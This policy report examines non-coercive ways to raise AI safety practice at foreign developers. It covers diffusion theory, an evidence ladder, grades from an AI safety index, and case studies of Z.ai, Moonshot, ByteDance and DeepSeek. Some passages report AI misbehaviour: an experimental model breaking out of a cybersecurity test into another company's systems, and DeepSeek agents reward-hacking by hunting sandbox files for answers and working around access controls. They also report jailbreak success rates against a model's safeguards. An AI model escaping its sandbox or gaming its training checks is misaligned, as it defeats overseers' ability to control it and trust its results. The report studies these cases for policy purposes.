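# Non-coercive ways to raise safety practice among AI developers in other countries

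## What it means to influence developers abroad without coercion

Companies in a handful of countries build the most capable AI models, and people nearly everywhere use them. Each developer answers mainly to the law of its own country. Governments, laboratories, standards bodies and scientists elsewhere often want that developer to test its systems more carefully or guard them better, but usually cannot order it to. They can instead offer a testing tool, an invitation to compare results, a certificate that buyers recognise, or a year's place in a research group. Much of the difficulty is in telling whether such an offer has changed what a developer does or only what it says.

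The problem is most acute with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were open-weight models from Chinese developers in August 2026, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use such a model as they like, including for cyber attacks. A user in Brazil can remove the safeguards that a Chinese laboratory built in, and a Brazilian regulator cannot order that laboratory to build sturdier ones.

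Closed models can also do damage outside their developer's own systems. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made the incident reportable but may not cover future ones. Regulators therefore have some reach over foreign developers, but it is partial and uncertain.

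A treaty could in principle close the gap, but Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026 that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). She thought the two leaders could still create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Most of the activity relevant to this report happens in that kind of political space.

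### Three definitions

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce the dangers of its systems. It includes testing a system for help with biological weapons before each release, but not statements or signed declarations in favour of such tests, although these may lead to testing. Improving practice is worthwhile even without new methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and calls for closing the gap between the state of the art and the state of practice.

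A frontier developer is an organisation that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, but lawmakers need a definition that is easier to measure. According to the National Law Review, California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Fixed thresholds suit a statute better than a comparison between countries, because a laboratory that is short of chips may reach similar capability with less computing, and a state-funded one may have little or no revenue.

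A non-coercive channel is a way to influence developers by offering them knowledge, tools, reputation or access, without threatening them, imposing sanctions or denying them supplies. This definition needs more defence than the other two, and that defence depends on how practices spread.

### Four ways a practice spreads

Political scientists have studied this for decades, mostly in governments. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, say that policy diffusion occurs when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Their null hypothesis is that each government decided by itself, on domestic grounds. They describe four mechanisms: learning, emulation, competition and coercion. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested the same four on antismoking laws in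 the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000, and found evidence for each.

Learning is a change of belief in response to evidence. Shipan and Volden give the example of someone who sees another person touch a hot burner and keeps their own hand away. A laboratory would be learning if it read that a rival's test had caught a model hiding its mistakes and then ran that test on its own models. Learners can also learn the wrong thing. In a study introduced by Simmons and colleagues, Lee and Strang found that rich countries acted on evidence that cutting public employment helped the economy but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it.

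Emulation, which Shipan and Volden call imitation, means copying another actor with little attention to the results of what it did. Their example is a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. The copying is often superficial. Many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but Strang and Chang, cited by Simmons and colleagues, found that welfare spending rose afterwards only in the developed ones. An AI company would be doing something similar if it published a safety framework (rules for testing its models for severe risks and for responding when a risk threshold is reached) because the leading laboratories have one, but hired nobody to run the tests.

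Competition influences choices by changing their payoffs. Developing countries, for example, were much more likely to sign a bilateral investment treaty, which improves foreign investors' legal protection, once their main rivals for trade and investment had signed one. Competition can also lower standards. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. They responded to their opponent's latest move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game is weak evidence about companies, but the result is consistent with the concern in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that frontier laboratories will engage in a race to the bottom.

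Coercion changes behaviour by manipulating the consequences of refusing. American states, for example, lowered speed limits and raised drinking ages to avoid losing federal highway money. Simmons and colleagues define coercion broadly to include physical force, economic pressure and even the monopolisation of information or expertise.

The four mechanisms by which policies spread (learning, competition, imitation and coercion) are hard to separate in practice. When a city bans smoking in restaurants, officials in a neighbouring city can learn from the ban, but they also have reason to consider where diners will go. This matters for AI because most non-coercive schemes rely on learning and assume that foreign developers will see that a good published tool works. In the conclusion to a book on policy diffusion, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition and emulation,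 but judged that governments could not meet the informational demands of textbook rational learning. Shipan and Volden are more hopeful about learning, at least for large cities. They found that large cities learned from others better than small ones did and imitated less, and that the effect of imitation faded sooner than the other effects. If developers resemble governments in this respect, which nobody has established, a well-resourced laboratory may adopt a practice on its merits, while a small one copies whatever the leaders appear to be doing.

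### Where persuasion becomes pressure

Gilardi (2016) counts three mechanisms on which scholars agree and leaves coercion out, but this does not settle which acts are coercive. Philosophers usually start by distinguishing threats from offers, an approach Kiener traces in *Coercion* to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the baseline used for comparison. Nozick distinguished two baselines, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a service. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed.

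The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, and a foreign firm that dislikes this market-access rule can decline to sell there. The rule leaves the firm worse off than last year, when it sold freely, but takes away nothing it was entitled to, since no company has a right to sell in someone else's market on its own terms. Entitlement seems the better baseline for product rules that bind domestic and foreign firms alike. However, a firm that earns most of its revenue in that market cannot really leave, and on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view, a proposal that leaves someone no acceptable alternative can coerce even when it is an offer. Declining to sell may also not free a firm from the rule. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš 2026) argues that models a company never releases publicly may still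 fall under the EU's AI Act.

Public criticism is the other hard case. If an evaluator shows that a model's safeguards fail easily and customers leave, the developer suffers a real loss, perhaps a larger one than a fine would cause. But the evaluator has made no proposal, and the customers have acted freely on accurate information. An offer to stay silent if the developer changes its practices would be different, because it fits Kiener's description of blackmail as an act that may be legitimate in itself but is improperly tied to a demand. Advance notice to the developer is fine, so long as publication follows whether or not the developer gives in.

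In this report, a channel of influence is non-coercive if a developer can refuse and lose only the benefit on offer, and if any condition attached to that benefit concerns the thing being offered. A market rule about the safety of models sold in that market meets this definition, as does truthful criticism, which carries no condition. Sanctions are coercive because they take away more than the benefit the developer refused. Withholding chips until a laboratory changes its testing also counts as coercive, though this is partly a stipulation, since someone could argue that chips and safety are connected.

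An offer can also be coercive. The philosopher David Zimmerman held that an offer coerces when the person making it is also keeping the other party from something better. By this standard, a government coerces a laboratory if it cuts off the laboratory's access to advanced chips and later offers to restore some in return for safety tests.

A foreign developer that meets European requirements for the models it sells in Europe is obeying the law. Its practices are evidence of non-coercive influence only where it also applies them to models and markets that the law does not cover.

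### Who acts, and through what

Governments can offer money, diplomatic cover and, most usefully, permission to cooperate on safety. Staff at frontier laboratories fear that working with competitors will draw antitrust scrutiny, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* recommends that governments create specific mechanisms for safety cooperation.

AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI, can offer testing skill and a counterpart to talk to. The British and American institutes agreed to share information, exchange expert staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). By contrast, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China's equivalent,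 the China AI Safety and Development Association, existed mainly to represent the country abroad and tested no models itself, although several of its member institutions did.

Laboratories hold most of the know-how, including tacit knowledge that people pick up by working together rather than from written instructions. Industry bodies can offer membership and the reputation that comes with it. Non-profits and individual scientists have less money and authority, but they can make a subject respectable. Singer and colleagues trace the Chinese association back to a small group of scientists who worried about AI risk in the late 2010s. Chinese experts then took part in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, which gave the topic standing in China without any treaty. But by June 2025, the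 association's work abroad had not yet led to substantive safety policy at home, in particular on rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models.

Other countries also influence the United States. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still only discussing it. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it used a Chinese open-weight model because American commercial models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

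These actors have seven main channels:

- Open safety tools: a developer or institute publishes software for testing or safeguarding models, and anyone may use it.
- Shared evaluations: organisations in different countries test the same models, compare methods and publish what they find.
- Industry peer review: members of an association inspect one another's work and report in confidence.
- Standards carried by trade: a developer adopts a practice because buyers or regulators in an export market expect it, and then keeps to it elsewhere.
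- Scientific exchange: researchers and former officials meet, write joint papers and carry arguments home.
- Transfer between laboratories: one developer gives another a specific safety technique, along with enough help to make it work.
- Training and the movement of people: engineers and officials learn a practice in one place and take it with them to the next.

### What older technologies can and cannot teach

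The AI field has only a few years of experience with any of these channels, while nuclear power, nuclear weapons, aviation, chemicals and biotechnology have decades. In each of those fields, an accident or misuse in one country can hurt people in others, and the people at risk have had to deal with operators they could not command, sometimes in rival states. RAND cites American help to the Soviet Union with locks for nuclear weapons as an example. The records are also long enough to show whether practice changed after the meetings ended. They probably make non-coercive influence look more effective than it is, because programmes that lasted leave more documents than those that ended early.

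AI differs from these precedents in two ways that affect almost every comparison. The first is that software is easy to copy. Sending a safety tool abroad costs almost nothing, whereas a reactor operator who wants a better cooling system has to buy and install one. Easy copying also works against safety once a model is released. Inspectors can return to a reactor year after year, but *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) stresses that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights. Outsiders therefore have to influence an open-weight developer before it releases a model. Copying also makes it harder to separate safety help from technical help. RAND points out that a test of whether a model can assist with cyber attacks could also be used to train a model to carry them out.

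The other difference is that AI safety methods are immature. An aviation inspector can compare an airline with procedures that have a long record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by an international group of independent experts, warns that evidence about the risks of AI is slow to emerge and difficult to assess, and that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. The Singapore finding that existing methods would have prevented many incidents still stands, but this uncertainty makes the basic precautions safer to export than the newest ones. It also weakens learning as a mechanism. Shipan and Volden could treat the wide adoption of smoking bans, with few repeals, as a sign of success because health research had separately shown that the bans worked. Few AI safety practices have been supported by such research, so wide adoption by laboratories is poor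 evidence that a practice makes their models safer.

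## Establishing what a developer does now and what would count as change

Someone who wants to change a foreign developer's safety practice needs a dated record of what the developer did beforehand. Without one, they may claim credit for a test the developer was already running, or miss a change that nobody announced. Most of the evidence comes from developers' own publications, so the record should also note how strongly each item indicates what the developer actually does.

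### A ladder of evidence

The evidence forms a ladder, from weakest to strongest:

1. A statement: the developer acknowledges a risk or expresses an intention.
2. A signed commitment: the developer promises specific actions, usually alongside other firms.
3. A published framework: the developer makes its safety framework public.
4. Tests run and reported: the developer publishes results, with enough detail for an outsider to judge them.
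5. A changed decision: the developer alters a release, a safeguard or its staffing because of what the tests found.

Evidence higher up is stronger because it usually requires a greater sacrifice from the developer and gives outsiders more to check. An executive can express concern without sacrificing anything, whereas a company that removes data from its training runs loses some capability. The word "because" matters in the last item, since a laboratory that moves employees into a safety team to simplify its management has not shown that a test result affected anything.

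The ladder ranks evidence that a practice exists, but a practice can exist without protecting anyone. Developers can also skip rungs or move back down. DeepSeek described its safeguards against cheating by its models without ever publishing a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A record of a developer's framework therefore needs the date and version of each text.

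### Who signed, and who published

The best-known promises are the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Gulf, South Korea and China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, to define what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Because the frameworks had to be public by a set date, anyone can check whether a signatory published one.

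Outside the United States, the South Korean internet company Naver, the Emirati AI company G42 and the Canadian developer Cohere signed the Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution, had not signed but published its own framework in July 2025. Mistral, the leading French developer, signed, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a full framework.

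Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments: Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. In December 2024, an industry alliance under a Chinese government research institute released domestic safety commitments from 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, these closely mirrored the Seoul commitments. In July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association oversaw a restatement that put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek was not among the signatories. Its absence could reflect a change of policy, a dislike of the new sponsor or a missed deadline, and none of these would show how the company tests its models.

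In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance was patchy worldwide. This was still true of Z.ai in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute wrote that the company had no published framework. An earlier table from the institute had listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. The July finding is more credible because it is newer and specifically recommends that Z.ai publish a framework. The older table also relied partly on companies' survey answers, and it listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, though the institute later found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

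No one seems to have checked all three Chinese signatories again. Nobody has shown that MiniMax or 01.AI has since published a framework, but either may have done so.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The index is the most convenient starting point for a baseline because it applies the same questions to companies in different countries. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from public documents, outside benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven experts, based in North America, Britain and China, then graded the domains they knew best against absolute standards, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

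| Developer | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | No |
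| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

One company each from the United States, China and Europe failed, and the European one came last. This is evidence against the assumptions that unsafe practice is mainly a Chinese problem and that a strict home regulator guarantees a careful developer. An American institute or a Chinese laboratory could therefore have as much to offer Mistral as a European one has to offer DeepSeek.

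The index is less informative about practices inside companies that publish little. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, cannot verify companies' claims, and cannot assess some critical work, such as the security that protects model weights from theft. The five companies that replied to the survey hold the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, and the index counts a reply as an indicator.

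The ranking changes in the current harms domain, which relies more on outside benchmarks of model behaviour and less on company documents. Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than Meta there, and DeepSeek scores higher than xAI. The domain also covers matters such as user privacy and military use, so it does not measure model behaviour alone. Even so, the results suggest that Chinese developers lose more marks for what they do not publish than for how their models behave. Mistral and xAI score poorly on both, so publishing more would not by itself fix their low scores.

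A change in a developer's grade may not reflect a change in its practice. DeepSeek fell from a D to an F between the winter and summer editions, but the institute also added two indicators and a reviewer in that time. The overall grade also combines different levels of action, since a company can earn credit for endorsing a public statement as well as for running tests. Someone who wants to know whether a developer has changed would do better to follow a single indicator, such as whether outsiders test its models before release, and read the evidence behind it.

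The index omits ByteDance and Moonshot, two developers that matter in 2026. A baseline for them, and for the companies that left the survey blank, has to come from launch posts, technical reports, job advertisements, conversations with staff and tests of the models, such as those that the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI runs for its risk monitor.

### Working out where a change came from

Attribution means showing that a change came from a particular channel rather than from domestic law, commercial interest or the developer's own experience. Because several causes can act together, it helps to ask whether the developer would have made the same change at the same time without the foreign contact. Timing, traces, testimony and comparison each help to answer that question.

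The contact can have caused a change only if the change came afterward, and late enough for the developer to have done the work involved. A company can rewrite a policy in a week, but retraining a large model takes longer. Timing is more useful for ruling out causes than for proving them, because a foreign test, a new regulation and a rival's product may all precede the same decision.

Traces are details that a developer would be unlikely to produce independently, such as a citation, a borrowed phrase or a foreign tool in its tests. When Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated models for severe risks in 2025, it used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. A borrowed phrase is weaker evidence of foreign influence on practice, since a company can copy vocabulary and change nothing else.

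Testimony from the people who made the decision can reveal causes that leave no record, such as a conversation at a conference, but witnesses have their own interests. A Chinese executive may prefer to credit national policy rather than an American rival, and a non-profit that organised a dialogue has an incentive to impress its funders. Separate accounts from people with different interests are stronger evidence than one side's account alone.

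Comparing developers that the channel reached with similar ones it did not reach is the closest thing to an experiment. If both groups made the same change at the same time, something else probably caused it. The comparison is imperfect because there are at most a few dozen frontier developers, they read one another's papers, and the ones that foreigners approach first tend to be the most capable.

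Attribution is fairly clear for the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024. They followed the Seoul text by seven months and closely matched it, so the foreign text very likely shaped what Chinese companies signed. But the influence is visible only in the commitments. Where a signatory has published no framework, there is no later change in practice to trace to Seoul.

In any country, observers can mistake the effects of domestic law for a developer's own initiative or the result of outside advice. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to independent leadership on safety. It also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. A Chinese adviser who had recommended such a framework to an American company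 that spring would have had little basis for claiming credit for the change.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company would use the delay to test and strengthen its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent the time on evaluation with vetted security partners. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as its reason for delaying an open release. This counts as a changed decision on the ladder, made by a company that had no published framework a month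 earlier.

Z.ai had a foreign example to follow and, because foreign evaluators had been watching it, a reason to expect scrutiny. In the spring, Anthropic had limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders to give them a head start over attackers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Z.ai's use of vetted partners resembles a brief version of that scheme. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Z.ai's previous model and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them (reported in Import AI, 2026).

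It had domestic reasons as well. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a September 2025 standards document in which Chinese experts had already raised the abuse of open-source models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping referred publicly to loss of control over AI, apparently for the first time, though DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that his concern may differ from that of safety researchers abroad. There was also a commercial attraction, since calling a model too dangerous to release immediately also advertises how capable it is.

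Z.ai's reason for the delay was more unusual than the delay itself. Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model in mid-July but planned to release the weights later, by 27 July, because it was still settling technical details with the firms that would host the model. A gap of a week or two between launch and weights can therefore occur without any safety concern, and Z.ai may have waited only a few days longer than it otherwise would have. Its public justification and its work with outside testers are better evidence of change than the length of the wait. Foreign influence on both is plausible, but no citation or testimony confirms it.

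The extra time may not have made the model safer. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, tried simple attacks on the model in simulations, and the attacks got past its safeguards at rates ranging from 64% to 100%.

### Kimi's limits on cyber offence

Moonshot's next release is a stronger case, partly because the company has a clear baseline. Moonshot launched K3 in July with a long post on its product site about coding, chip design and video editing (Kimi, 2026). The post had no section on misuse testing or safeguards. Moonshot promised in it a technical report with more on evaluations, so the post is better evidence of what the company chose to advertise than of everything it tested.

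On 24 October Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the environments used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It said the model kept its general coding skills. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot therefore reported a test and changed a safeguard at a measurable loss of capability, but K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, K3, so the change only limited the increase in hacking ability.

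The obvious domestic explanation is the draft export controls that China published eight days earlier, but they could have caused the change only if Moonshot knew about them in advance. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) lists 23 AI technologies in the draft, which would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities. Moonshot could hardly have filtered its data, trained the model and compared two versions in eight days, though it may have had advance notice, since ministries often consult large firms. Enforcement also looked light. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an account linked to state television as saying that AI companies could commercialise as usual.

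The foreign explanation fits the timing better. On 23 July, the British and American government testing bodies published a preliminary assessment which found that K3's safeguards had failed to stop it from taking part in offensive cyber operations (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*). Moonshot still released K3's weights within days. If the criticism had an effect, it was on the next model. Three months is probably long enough to change the later stages of training, though perhaps not to train a model of that size from scratch.

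Moonshot's wording also faintly suggests that the British institute's July analysis influenced it. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The institute had described its analysis in similar terms, as the distance between open models and the closed cyber frontier. Such wording is too common to prove much. A citation of foreign research on filtering training data, or a Moonshot engineer's account of what the July analysis prompted, would be much stronger evidence.

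Comparing tested and untested models is difficult because foreign institutes choose the most capable models to test, and the developers of those models have the most reason to worry about misuse regardless. A fair comparison would need an equally capable Chinese open-weight model that the British and Americans had not tested, and such a model is unlikely to exist. On the available evidence, foreign testing probably contributed to Moonshot's decision, alongside general alarm about AI hacking and an expectation that Chinese regulators would act.

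### ByteDance's new department

ByteDance changed its organisation on 13 October, when its AI laboratory, Seed, created a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, whose head reports to the head of Seed. The department will write specifications for how models should behave, run safety evaluations, train models to stay within authorised limits and monitor risks, including those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet The Paper, calls it the first such department at a Chinese frontier laboratory.

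Much of the staff of ByteDance's new AI safety unit came from an existing Responsible AI team and from the team that works on chat, so less of the effort is new than the name suggests. Tech Times UK's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports a plan to recruit ten researchers worldwide, which is the addition that outsiders can count. Observers could also count the same change twice. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a different unit, formed in August, which mainly sources, cleans and checks training data.

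The name of the October department may reflect foreign influence, because OpenAI has used "Preparedness" for its own work on severe risks since 2023. But the department's creation also has a good domestic explanation. In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The guidance requires agents to stay within the authority that users give them, and calls for attack detection and third-party evaluation. In *字节Seed单设安全部门*, an analysis for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 郑 sees an overlap between the guidance and the department's duties but doubts that regulation alone explains the reorganisation. The guidance does not obviously explain the department's work on weapons risks, which may draw on foreign frameworks or other Chinese standards.

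Commercial motives may be enough to explain the rest. ByteDance's Doubao assistant had 382 million active users in June, and the company wants businesses to let its agents handle files and internal systems. Those customers care about permissions and records of what an agent did. As 郑 points out, ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department can demand more tests or suspend a feature. Until the department stops or alters something, it is evidence of a funded intention, but not that a test has changed a decision. The plan to work with outside evaluators, which both TechNode and Yicai Global mention, will be easier to check, since anyone can see whether an independent group has published results on a Seed model.

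### DeepSeek and reward hacking

In September 2026, DeepSeek published unusually frank accounts of how its models misbehave in training, although it would look like the least promising company if judged by signatures and grades. It did not sign in Seoul, dropped out of the Chinese pledge, left the index's survey blank and received an F. The misbehavior is reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on one of its models, reports that the company's researchers frequently saw agents attempt it.

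The same researchers say they responded by running each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and limiting which files and network connections it can reach. If an agent crashes its sandbox, the training system records the attempt as a failure and sends back a penalty signal. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform. According to 金融界's machine-written summary, *DeepSeek新论文介绍智能体训练评测沙箱平台DSec* (2026), some agents searched the platform's management files for leftover answers. After engineers added access controls, some agents still tried to reach the protected files indirectly. DeepSeek concluded that no single mechanism would stop every form of misbehaviour, and that it would have to keep watching for new ones.

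This safeguard changed because of observed behaviour, so it belongs near the top of the ladder. However, DeepSeek gives few figures on how often the cheating occurs or how much the controls reduce it. The index could not have included the safeguard because the institute stopped collecting evidence in June.

There is little sign that foreign safety work influenced DeepSeek's efforts to stop reward hacking. The *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* report mentions foreign software, including Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, but DeepSeek used it to make its model better at programming, so not every foreign tool is evidence of safety influence. The company's own experience is enough to explain the work. An agent that steals the answers learns to cheat and inflates its test scores, which wastes computing power and leaves engineers unsure how good their model is. DeepSeek would have needed to fix that even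 if nobody abroad had written about reward hacking. A foreign laboratory with a better way of catching such cheating could therefore offer DeepSeek something it already wants.

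## Deciding what can be shared safely and lawfully

A laboratory outside China that has a better way to catch reward hacking must decide how much of it to share with DeepSeek. The method might include a published paper, some code, and a collection of tricks that the laboratory's own models have used. A reader could learn how to cheat from the collection as easily as how to catch cheating. A sender should therefore screen each part of an offer separately.

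For each component, the sender needs to know what else the recipient could do with it, what it reveals about the sender, whether sharing it requires granting access that someone could abuse, and whether either country's law restricts the transfer. The sender then weighs the answers against the harm that will continue if it shares nothing. A component that can't be shared in full can often be shared in a narrower form, such as a description of a test without its questions.

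### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

Universities and companies already screen foreign partners, mainly by checking sanctions lists, military links and lists of controlled goods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that few of these checks consider the particular technology involved, and proposes four risks to look for in AI safety research.

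One risk is that cooperation advances dangerous capabilities everywhere, because techniques that make a model safer can also make it more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, has done both. A related risk is that a rival gains more than the sender. This matters to a country that thinks it is ahead, even if the most advanced systems get no better.

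Cooperation can also expose sensitive information about things other than AI. Researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted attack could do to it. Suspicion that sensitive information is leaking can end an exchange, as it did between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in the late 1990s. A partner could also use the cooperation to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software or misusing shared computers.

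### Why verification and protocols look safer

Bucknall and colleagues assess these risks in four areas of research: verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on the first two, though they do not advise against cooperating on the others.

Verification mechanisms are technical procedures for confirming a claim someone has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used or whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. Verification can usually be limited to what the developer has declared, whereas an evaluation might reveal capabilities the developer never suspected. The researchers compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

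Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors who enter a data centre to count chips may also see its security systems, and a partner could build a flaw into the verification tools that later lets it fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Many of the methods are also immature, but better verification would let outsiders such as the Future of Life Institute check companies' claims about themselves.

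Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including safety frameworks, common definitions of an AI incident, and standards for protecting model weights from theft. Writing them together should not advance anyone's capabilities, because they mostly record what all the parties already know, and it requires no access to anyone else's models. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often use standard-setting to favour their own industries, and a protocol that satisfies everyone may lose its scientific rigour.

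Infrastructure includes testing software and shared computing clusters. It is riskier to share because it has many uses. For example, a cluster that runs large safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. General testing software is an exception, since it doesn't have to reveal anything sensitive.

Evaluations vary most in how many secrets they require. Testing whether a model produces biased or false statements requires few, but testing its skill at cyber attacks may require many. Evaluators also use elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting the best possible performance from a model and can directly improve a product. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their reasoning models. Even a score alone can help someone who wants a dangerous capability see whether they are making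 progress.

This ranking covers only risk, since Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to compare benefits. The safest things to share may also change safety practice the least. A jointly written framework, for example, reaches only the middle of the evidence ladder. A technique that makes a model harder to misuse could do more good, but sharing it carries more risk.

### The case for avoiding technical subjects

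RAND is stricter, suggesting that it may be safer for the United States to avoid technical cooperation with China and concentrate on risk-management protocols, incident reporting, "red lines" for unacceptable capabilities, and lessons from running a safety institute. That seems to exclude some of the verification research that Bucknall and colleagues favour.

RAND is concerned that sharing safety techniques also passes on capabilities, in several ways. Some techniques already have two uses, such as human feedback, which can train a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Communist Party ideology. Others, such as the cyber tests mentioned earlier, need some adaptation. The effects of sharing basic insights are the least predictable. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inner workings of models, mostly want to establish whether a system is safe, but a few of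 their discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips, as many in China are.

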